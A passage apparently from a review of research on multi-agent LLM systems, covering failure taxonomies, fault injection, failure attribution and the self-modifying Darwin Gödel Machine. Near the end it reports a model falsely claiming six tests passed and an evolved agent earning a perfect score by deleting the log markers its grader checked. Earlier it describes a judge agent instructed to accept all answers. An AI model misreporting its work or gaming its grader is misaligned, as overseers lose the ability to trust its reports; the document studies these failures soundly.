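In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran published multi-agent systems with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared the gains with those originally reported for ChatGPT. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

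| System and benchmark | ChatGPT, one agent → several | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent → several |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

A gain has to shrink as the single agent approaches 100%, so these figures partly reflect easy benchmarks. But the teams also eliminated a smaller share of the single agent's errors with Gemini than with ChatGPT. The share fell from 63% to 31% for MetaGPT, from 33% to 6% for self-collaboration, and from 35% to 13% for debate.

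Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of debate gives one explanation, which is in effect the break-even rule for critics applied to discussion. If a round of discussion corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 5 percentage points, while agents that start at 90% lose 2.5. The model assumes that these two rates don't depend on the agents' accuracy, which is doubtful because the mistakes strong agents still make are probably harder to correct.

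Gao and colleagues also looked at how the teams failed. About 80% of the examples were ties, because both designs solved the hardest subtask or both failed it. In some of the others, a reviewer overwhelmed the coder with unnecessary edge cases. In a mathematics debate, one agent had found the right answer, 55, but a summary between rounds dropped it and the same agent later settled on 28. The exception to the trend was AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where teams consistently beat the single agent. But the teams also wrote 11 times as many tokens there, so the result is weak evidence about whether the structure helped.

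Tests on newer models mostly agree. Tran and Kiela ran Gemini 3 Pro on MuSiQue without a thinking limit, and it scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential pipeline. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator that had a database agent and a policy adviser. It used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each team could write about four times as many tokens as the single agent used in one of its longer conversations. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

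The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairs of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these pairs, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that a team will help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for three low-scoring pairs, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also made no measurable difference to wrongful changes to the database, which an extra policy check should prevent.

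This team was seriously flawed, though, because its orchestrator gave orders to the database agent without having seen the descriptions of that agent's tools. Only a quarter of its orders to change data went through exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. A team without this flaw might have lost by much less. The team also won by 10 points in the pair that had been tied when a different model played the customer.

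Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, gave a single agent and a team of three (a planner, an executor and a critic) the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the team scored 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%. The difference was not significant, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The researchers used only one small model.

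Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine studies includes 123 cases in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could sample several answers. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the team was not ahead in 74%, and it scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the review is not a fair sample. It also includes the studies by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results.

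All these comparisons count tokens or calls, but a token from a small model can cost far less than one from a leading model. *Delegent* (2026) describes a leading model that hands work to a cheap subagent, Qwen3.8-27B. On 694 search questions, the pair got 663 right, as many as the leading model alone, at 41% of the cost. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the pair solved at least as many tasks as the leading model alone, at 38% of the cost. The savings were smaller when the leading model had to do much of the reading itself.

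## How orchestrated systems fail

Success rates show how often a team of agents fails, but not why. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of multi-agent runs and sorted the failures into types. Other researchers have broken such systems on purpose to see which ones recover, or repeated the same tasks to see how consistent the results are.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

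Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Expert annotators built a list of categories as they read them. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who hadn't helped write the definitions would probably agree less. A language model, whose labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

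| Group | What goes wrong | Share of failures | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% | Yes |
| | It steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% | No |
| | It repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| | It loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% | Yes |
| | It doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | The conversation restarts for no reason | 2.2% | Yes |
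| | An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if it should have asked the user |
| | It drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| | It withholds information from another agent | 0.85% | No |
| | It ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| | It acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| Verification (23.5%) | The run ends too early | 6.2% | Yes |
| | Nobody checks the result, or not fully | 8.2% | Yes |
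| | The check itself is wrong | 9.1% | Yes |

The last column is based on the modes' definitions, because Cemri and colleagues labelled no single-agent runs. Only three of the fourteen modes need a second agent, and they make up about 4% of the failures. The total would be 13% if every missed clarification and restarted conversation also happened between agents. Wang and colleagues found that coordination faults had a share of 8%, which is between these two figures.

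Orchestration may still contribute to the common failures. A subagent may repeat a step because it can't see that another agent has finished it, and this would appear in the table as ordinary repetition. Testing whether extra agents make the common failures more frequent would require labelled runs of a single agent on the same tasks. The fourteen failure types also come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their records private, and adds failures that match none of the fourteen, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

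ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, provides an example from the first group. Cemri and colleagues asked it for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote one with a fixed list of words. It did so again after they explicitly ruled out a fixed list. A single coding agent could easily make the same mistake.

An example from the second group did depend on having two agents. On AppWorld, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't pass this on and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. A single agent would have had both the instruction and the documentation in its context, and could have corrected the username.

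In the third group, ChatDev's reviewer approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. Nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs when run.

The systems, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on different benchmarks, so we can't use these rates to rank them, and newer models would presumably fail less often on the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems, either by rewriting the agents' prompts or changing how the agents work together.

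| System and benchmark | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, ProgramDev (small programs) | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The paper describes the change behind the largest gain, 15.6 points, in two ways. In one, ChatDev got an extra check of the program against the user's overall goal. In the other, its agents kept working until the one playing the chief technology officer was satisfied. Either change strengthens verification in a system that had failed three tasks in four. By the break-even rule, a verifier is most likely to help when a system fails that often. The scores match 8, 11 and 13 successes on 32 tasks, so the whole gain may come from five programs, and the repaired system still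 failed on most of the tasks.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, argues that failures between agents are the hardest to fix because agents don't keep track of what the others need to know, and better prompts won't change that. He expects the solutions to be structural. ChatDev's results fit this view, but AG2 gained at least as much from new prompts as from a new structure.

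### Breaking a system on purpose

A trace can't show what would have happened without a particular mistake. Fault injection can come closer to showing a mistake's effect, because the experimenter adds a known fault to a working system and watches what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

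Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inject 15 types of fault in three ways:

- **Changing prompts (4 types).** They give an agent two conflicting roles, order it to trust another agent unconditionally, or make the user's request contradictory or vague.
- **Rewriting what an agent produces (8 types).** They turn its plan into an unworkable one, remove a requirement, insert an invented fact, or cut its conversation history. They also tamper with its tool calls.
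- **Rerouting messages (3 types).** They return a message to its sender, deliver it many times, or send it to agents that have no use for it.

They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Camel pairs a "user" agent with an assistant, and in these tests the pair shopped on a simulated website. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back for criticism and repair. The robustness score takes the tasks a system solves without a fault and gives the share it still solves with one. Ranges in the table cover the two models.

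| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | – | over 89% |
| Missing information | over 90% | about 67% | – |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 61–70% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | – | 17–41% |
| Unconditional trust | 0% | 0% | 6–71% |

MetaGPT's losses illustrate cascading errors. Each agent builds on the previous agent's output, so a bad plan leads to a bad design and then bad code, and no later stage sends the plan back. These results show how errors spread more directly than Kim and colleagues' error-amplification figures do, because Jia and colleagues know where each error began. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case without an injected fault, in which the later agents in a forecasting pipeline committed to a confident probability without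 checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents that criticised one another's forecasts persuaded a correct minority to change its view.

MetaGPT did well when information went missing, because its agents share a pool of messages and can look up what the last message left out. This supports Yan's advice to share context. MetaGPT also scored over 93% on misrouted and duplicated messages, because ordinary code filtered them out before any agent read them. Malformed tool calls were similarly easy to repair with error messages and automatic retries.

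Some of the low scores are hard to blame on the design. If the user asks to sort by revenue and the injected version replaces this with "organize the data appropriately", the system can't recover the original request without asking. Jia and colleagues saw agents notice such a problem and then guess, because the harness gave them no way to ask the user.

A stronger model seemed to help less than the right structure. With invented facts, MetaGPT scored 45% on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3. With unworkable plans, it scored 56% and 44%. Table-Critic, which uses a critique loop, scored about 45 points above that 44%. But each system ran on its own benchmark, so the gap also reflects the difference between writing code and reading tables. Each task also ran only once per condition. Camel solved just 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 and no injected fault, and some of those would probably have failed on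 a second try, even without a fault.

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025), compared structures in six systems on four tasks. When one agent made deliberate mistakes, performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector that corrects messages recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. This is good evidence for orchestration, but the study tested only how well a team tolerates a faulty agent, not whether the tasks needed a team.

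In one test, Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept everything the answering agent produced, then put errors into the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 the system kept 71% of its successes, because the judge often ignored the instruction and criticised the answer anyway. With GPT-5 the judge followed the instruction, and the system kept 6%. Jia and colleagues conclude that better models can be less robust, but the instruction amounts to switching off the verifier, and GPT-5 did as it was told. An agent that can rewrite prompts could introduce such an instruction itself, which is one reason to have a person approve changes to a verifier's prompt.

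Extra reflection within a single agent doesn't always help it recover from faults either. In ReliabilityBench, a test that injects faults into agents' tools, plain ReAct agents recovered from 80.9% of faults and Reflexion agents from 67.3%, according to tianpan.co (2026).

### One, three, five and seven agents

None of these experiments measured whether a system succeeds every time. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran each of four designs of increasing size several times on Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks.

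The smallest design is a single agent. The three-agent design has a solver, a tester that can send work back, and a summarizer. The five-agent design adds an explorer, which studies the environment first, and an approver, which can return work to the solver or the tester. In the seven-agent design, a planner and a solver share the solving, and a refiner makes corrections after the tests. A loop is a route that can return work to an earlier agent. In the table, consistency is the number of tasks the system solved in every run, as a share of those it solved at least once.

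| Agents | Loops | GPT-5-mini: accuracy | GPT-5-mini: consistency | GPT-5-nano: accuracy | GPT-5-nano: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.6% | 42% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | 34.1% | 46% | 9.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 3 | 34.8% | 36% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 7 | 5 | 31.5% | 46% | 10.5% | 5% |

With GPT-5-mini, the five-agent system seems to be the most accurate and the least consistent. But it ran five times while others ran as few as three, and the consistency measure falls as the number of runs grows. Each extra run gives a system another chance to fail a task it had solved every time before, or to solve by luck a task it had never solved.

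Counting tasks gives a fairer comparison. The single agent solved 38 tasks at least once and, going by the percentages, 16 of them in all three runs. The five-agent system solved 47 at least once and 17 in all five runs, a stricter test than three runs. The seven-agent system solved 39 at least once and 18 in every run. So each design reliably solved only 18% to 20% of the 89 tasks. The added agents don't appear to have made the system less consistent, but they did very little to make it dependable. Sander and colleagues consider inconsistency the main obstacle to using such systems in production.

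The five-agent system beat the seven-agent one by about three tasks per run, and time limits may explain the difference. The seven-agent system ran out of time on an average of 50 tasks per run, compared with about three for the single agent, so it might have done better with a longer limit. Output also roughly doubled with three agents and quadrupled with seven. Sander and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same number of tokens, so the five-point gain from one agent to five may come from extra computation.

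GPT-5-nano scored under 10% as a single agent and gained almost nothing from any of the designs. This is evidence against the rule that extra agents help when a single agent scores below 45%. A verifier that runs on a very weak model may not catch enough errors to be useful.

In 70% of the five-agent system's runs with GPT-5-mini, no agent sent work back, and the approver did so in only 19 of 257 runs. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents adopt the earlier agents' reading of the task, so once the tester agrees with the solver, the approver has little reason to object. They recommend telling reviewers to be adversarial, but they didn't test this. A harsher reviewer would also reject more correct work.

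### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, a developer has to find out which agent caused it and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of this task with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. CaptainAgent automatically assembled 126 of these systems, and the other is Magentic-One.

They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts looked for it by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had visited. This took 84 hours in all, about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

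Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
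| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports that the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this, but the two figures come from different methods. The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than guessing at identifying the step, and even 14.2% is only slightly better than guessing.

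Errors are hardest to locate in long runs. Magentic-One's logs have up to 130 steps, and on the longest ones every method's accuracy at finding the exact step was close to zero. Using the whole log to choose the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 13.8% with the step-by-step method. Accuracy is higher if a developer needs only the approximate location of the error. GPT-4o came within five steps of it 43% of the time when it read the whole log.

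The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three identified the web surfer as the Magentic-One agent that experts had blamed most often. But expert labels can be wrong too, as with the Magentic-One crashes that annotators mostly blamed on agents other than the orchestrator.

When a single agent fails, we know which agent was responsible, but we still have to find the step where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues included no single-agent runs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty comes from having several agents. Diagnosis was less accurate on longer logs, so the failures of a single agent that works for a hundred steps may be almost as hard to diagnose as those of a multi-agent system.

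Most work since then has tried to provide better evidence of causes. *Aegis* generates errors automatically and has produced 9,533 runs with labelled faulty agents. This avoids the hours of reading, but the generated errors may differ from those agents make on their own. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several newer attribution methods, including AgenTracer, a small model trained on runs with injected faults and on runs its developers replayed with one step changed. Tools for everyday use are less advanced. The tracing tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records normal and disturbed runs in a comparable form but doesn't yet rank likely causes, so developers still read the traces themselves.

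Replaying a run with one step corrected comes closest to testing Zhang and colleagues' definition directly. But an agent that solves a task only some of the time may succeed on the replay whether or not the corrected step caused the failure, so a developer would have to replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it.

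## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code

An agent that can find the cause of its own failures could try to repair itself by editing its prompts, tools or control loop. The hard part is knowing whether an edit helps. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, first published in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces the proof with a test on coding tasks.

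### Proving that a change helps

In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber describes a computer whose software starts with axioms about its hardware, its own program and whatever its designer knows about its surroundings. The software also has a goal, such as maximizing expected future reward, and a proof searcher that works through pairs of programs and proofs. When the searcher finds a proof that running the paired program would rewrite the machine for the better, the machine runs that program. The rewrite can change anything, including the proof searcher. According to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, every such rewrite is the best possible one for the goal, within the limits that Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove. The machine can't make a useful change unless it can prove that the change is useful.

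For a language-model agent, that would be nearly every change. Suppose the agent that fixed the invoice bug considers a new standing rule to write a failing test before any edit. To prove that the rule helps, it would need axioms, which nobody has, describing how a model with billions of weights will respond to the rule and which bug reports will arrive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about tools in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, noting that a test runner that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore measured the effect of each change instead of trying to prove it.

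### The loop

Their system starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. It has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
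3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

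1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 20% gets 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be the next parent. This keeps the search from always building on the top-scoring agent.

The agent can change its prompts, tools and workflow. It can't change the model's weights, the diagnosis step, the tests, or the fixed code that decides which new versions to keep and which versions to use as parents for later ones.

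### From 20% to 50%

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, producing one child per iteration. On SWE-bench Verified, whose soundness is now in doubt, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. They tested children on 10 tasks, then on 50 more, and tested only the leading agents on a total of 200. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects, and most come from Django. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

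On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, attempted the tasks, while Claude still edited the agent's code. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot and $350 on SWE-bench.

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
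|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent also makes better edits, contributed less. When the starting agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as either of the two lower versions in the table, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so the gaps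 between versions are uncertain.

They then gave the starting agent and the best agent other models to run on:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
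| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

(The Polyglot figures here are for the full benchmark.)

The improvements carried over to other models on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the gain almost disappeared with either Claude model. The paper presents both sets of results as evidence of transfer. The original agent, with no self-modification, also scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0%) than the agent produced by 80 rounds of self-modification did with o3-mini.

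The difference may come from the crude editor. SWE-bench tasks often need small changes in several large files, where overwriting whole files is a serious handicap. Most Polyglot tasks require writing one file from scratch, which a strong model can manage with the same editor. If so, part of the rise on SWE-bench came from repairing a fault that the researchers had built into the starting agent to keep it simple. SWE-agent's score of 33.6% on the full benchmark, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggests this too.

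The improvements partly carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

### Did the agent become more complex?

Six edits lead from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench.

| Edit | What it did to the design |
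|---|---|
| Reject a patch that is empty or changes only tests, and try again, up to three attempts | Added a check and a retry loop |
| Show a chosen range of lines from a file | Extended a tool |
| Replace an exact piece of text in a file | Took the place of the command that overwrote whole files |
| Summarise older messages when the context is full | Added a fallback step |
| Write up to three solutions, run the project's existing tests on each, and have a model help choose | Added attempts, tests and a judge |
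| Show each new attempt the earlier ones with their test results, and use the judge only to break ties | Added information, but saved some calls to the judge |

Every edit made the program longer, and three of them added new steps to the agent's work. The second and third only improved the editor. The paper singles out the third as a key innovation because many later agents descended from the version that introduced it. It makes sense that so many did, since a better way to edit a file helps with nearly every task.

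The retries and the choice among several solutions are weaker evidence that complexity helps. Kapoor and colleagues found on HumanEval that extra attempts plus a test can account for an elaborate agent's whole advantage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test the starting agent with a normal editor and simple retries, so nobody knows how much the best agent's other features add. The best agent the search found did about as well as OpenHands, a good open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

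The procedure also favours additions. In the diagnosis step, o1 is prompted to identify a feature or tool to add or improve, but never one to remove. The weight formula rewards a high score but doesn't penalise a long program or a high running cost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A search that penalised cost might have found simpler agents with similar scores.

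They also concede that better models have allowed harnesses to become simpler on current coding benchmarks. They think harder real-world work will still need parts that a model can't replace, such as external memory and parallel workflows, but their experiments don't test this.

### A better agent from an unreliable process

In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code. The paper doesn't report how many of the 41 scored below their parents. At least two did, at iterations 4 and 56, and both still became ancestors of the best agent.

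Individual self-edits are therefore unreliable, even though the search as a whole produced a much better agent. Suppose an agent adopted every edit without testing it, and each edit had the same 51% chance of leaving it able to edit code. After four edits, it would still be able to edit code only 7% of the time. The archive and the tests make such failures harmless, because the program discards the broken child and returns to an earlier version. A deployed agent that rewrites its own harness without these protections would need to make far safer edits than this one did.

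Self-modification may have made the edits somewhat safer. When the starting agent made every edit, only 26 of 80 child agents worked. But that comparison also uses one run of each version, and the two searches edited different parent agents.

None of these experiments measured reliability, because the researchers did not run the best agent several times on each task. The new steps could have made the agent more consistent, since retrying after an empty patch fixes one kind of random failure, or they could have raised only its average score.

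### The best of many noisy scores

A search like this picks its winner by score, and the scores are noisy. If an agent has a true success rate p and each of its m tasks is an independent draw, the standard error of its score is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/m)

At 30% on 50 tasks, this is about 6.5 points. Now suppose a search produces 40 agents that are all equally good. The highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean, so the best agent would score about

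30% + 2.2 × 6.5% ≈ 44%

The search would appear to produce a gain of 14 points even though all the agents were equally good. With 200 tasks per agent, the apparent gain would be about 7 points.

These figures describe the worst case. Real agents in an archive differ in ability, so the highest scorer is usually one of the better ones. They also all take the same tasks, so luck comes only from inconsistency in each agent's own performance. The less consistent the agents are, the more likely the search is to pick one with a lucky score, and the more it overstates its result. Even when the agents are perfectly consistent, the winner can still be better suited to those tasks than to others.

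The Polyglot results look like a case of this. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got 14.0% and 14.2%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The best agent's seven-point drop is about one standard error for 50 tasks, so chance in the choice of tasks could also explain it. But the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so the score on the other tasks was probably lower than 30.7%.

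Because the scores were noisy, Zhang, Hu and colleagues retested the leading SWE-bench agents on 140 more tasks. They also repeated the Polyglot search twice and got a mean of 40.7% over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the search works repeatedly. But averaging the runs doesn't remove the selection effect, because each of the three scores seems to be the best of many on the same 50 tasks, which would inflate the mean too.

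The best agent has no separate SWE-bench score on fresh tasks, and the 200 tasks used to score it include the 60 that helped select it. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain a 30-point rise, and the same agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a new set of runs. The agent was almost certainly much better than its starting point, but the exact size of the gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

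### The safety case

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran all agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with time limits and limited network access. The agents could edit their own code but not the host computer. The archive kept every change with its ancestry, so a person could trace a fault and return to an earlier version. The researchers did not use the agents for real software work and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

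People supervised the experiments but did not approve each change before the system tested it. That is acceptable in a sandbox, but it would be weak oversight for an agent that works on a company's code, because a person might look at a change only after something had gone wrong. The paper itself raises much of the critics' argument, warning that optimizing only for benchmark scores could amplify faults the benchmark doesn't measure with each generation, and that the code could become too complex for people to understand.

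The researchers reply that self-modification could also make agents safer if the score rewarded safety. They tried this on a real fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool when its context was very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false record stays in the agent's context, so the agent later takes it as fact.

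In a separate run of 150 iterations, the researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this fault. One agent scored 1.67, after its ancestors had learned to detect and delete invented tool results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the log markers that the check relied on, which did not solve the problem. The researchers noticed this because they could read the recorded changes. Selection by score alone would have ranked the second agent higher.

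So the reply has some support, but only from one run with three tasks per agent. The run also suggests that the choice of score matters more than the intention behind it, and that the agent must not have access to the grader or the records the grader reads.

### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own score to judge how promising it is as a parent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that this score is a poor guide, because an agent can do well on the benchmark and still produce poor descendants. They instead judge an agent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they also showed that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system can only estimate that value,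 though pooling results from many descendants should at least make the estimate less dependent on one agent's lucky score.

After a search on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested their best agent on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. They describe its performance as "human-level", meaning that it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people, not that it matched human programmers.

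Other systems differ in which agent makes the edits or when it makes them. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, from about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent so far edits the code to produce the next version. This is close to the version in the ablation table that always chose the best scorer, which scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench than the full Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent as changing its tools while it works on a problem, instead of in a separate search beforehand.

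### Letting the improvement procedure change

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't revise its diagnosis step, which people wrote for coding. This matters less for a coding agent, because getting better at programming is also likely to make it better at editing its own code. An agent that gets better at judging research papers has no such advantage. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and lets the second part rewrite itself too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent, an earlier system, could also edit its own improvement procedure.

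Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a better experimental design than the 2025 study. They ran each method five times and, outside coding, tested the chosen agents on tasks the search had not used. In one of these domains the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper, and in the other it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. The table gives median test scores after 100 iterations.

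| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each domain | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |

The scores of zero on paper review exaggerate the gain. The starting agent failed because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the early improvement was learning to use that format. Hyperagents clearly beat the original system, but their lead over the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that an editable procedure can replace adapting the system to a new field by hand. Hyperagents showed no sign of an advantage in coding, which the original procedure already suited.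 They scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Results can also vary widely between runs of the same search. Without an archive, the median on paper review was zero, but the 95% confidence interval reached 56%, so a single run could have made that version look either useless or fairly effective.

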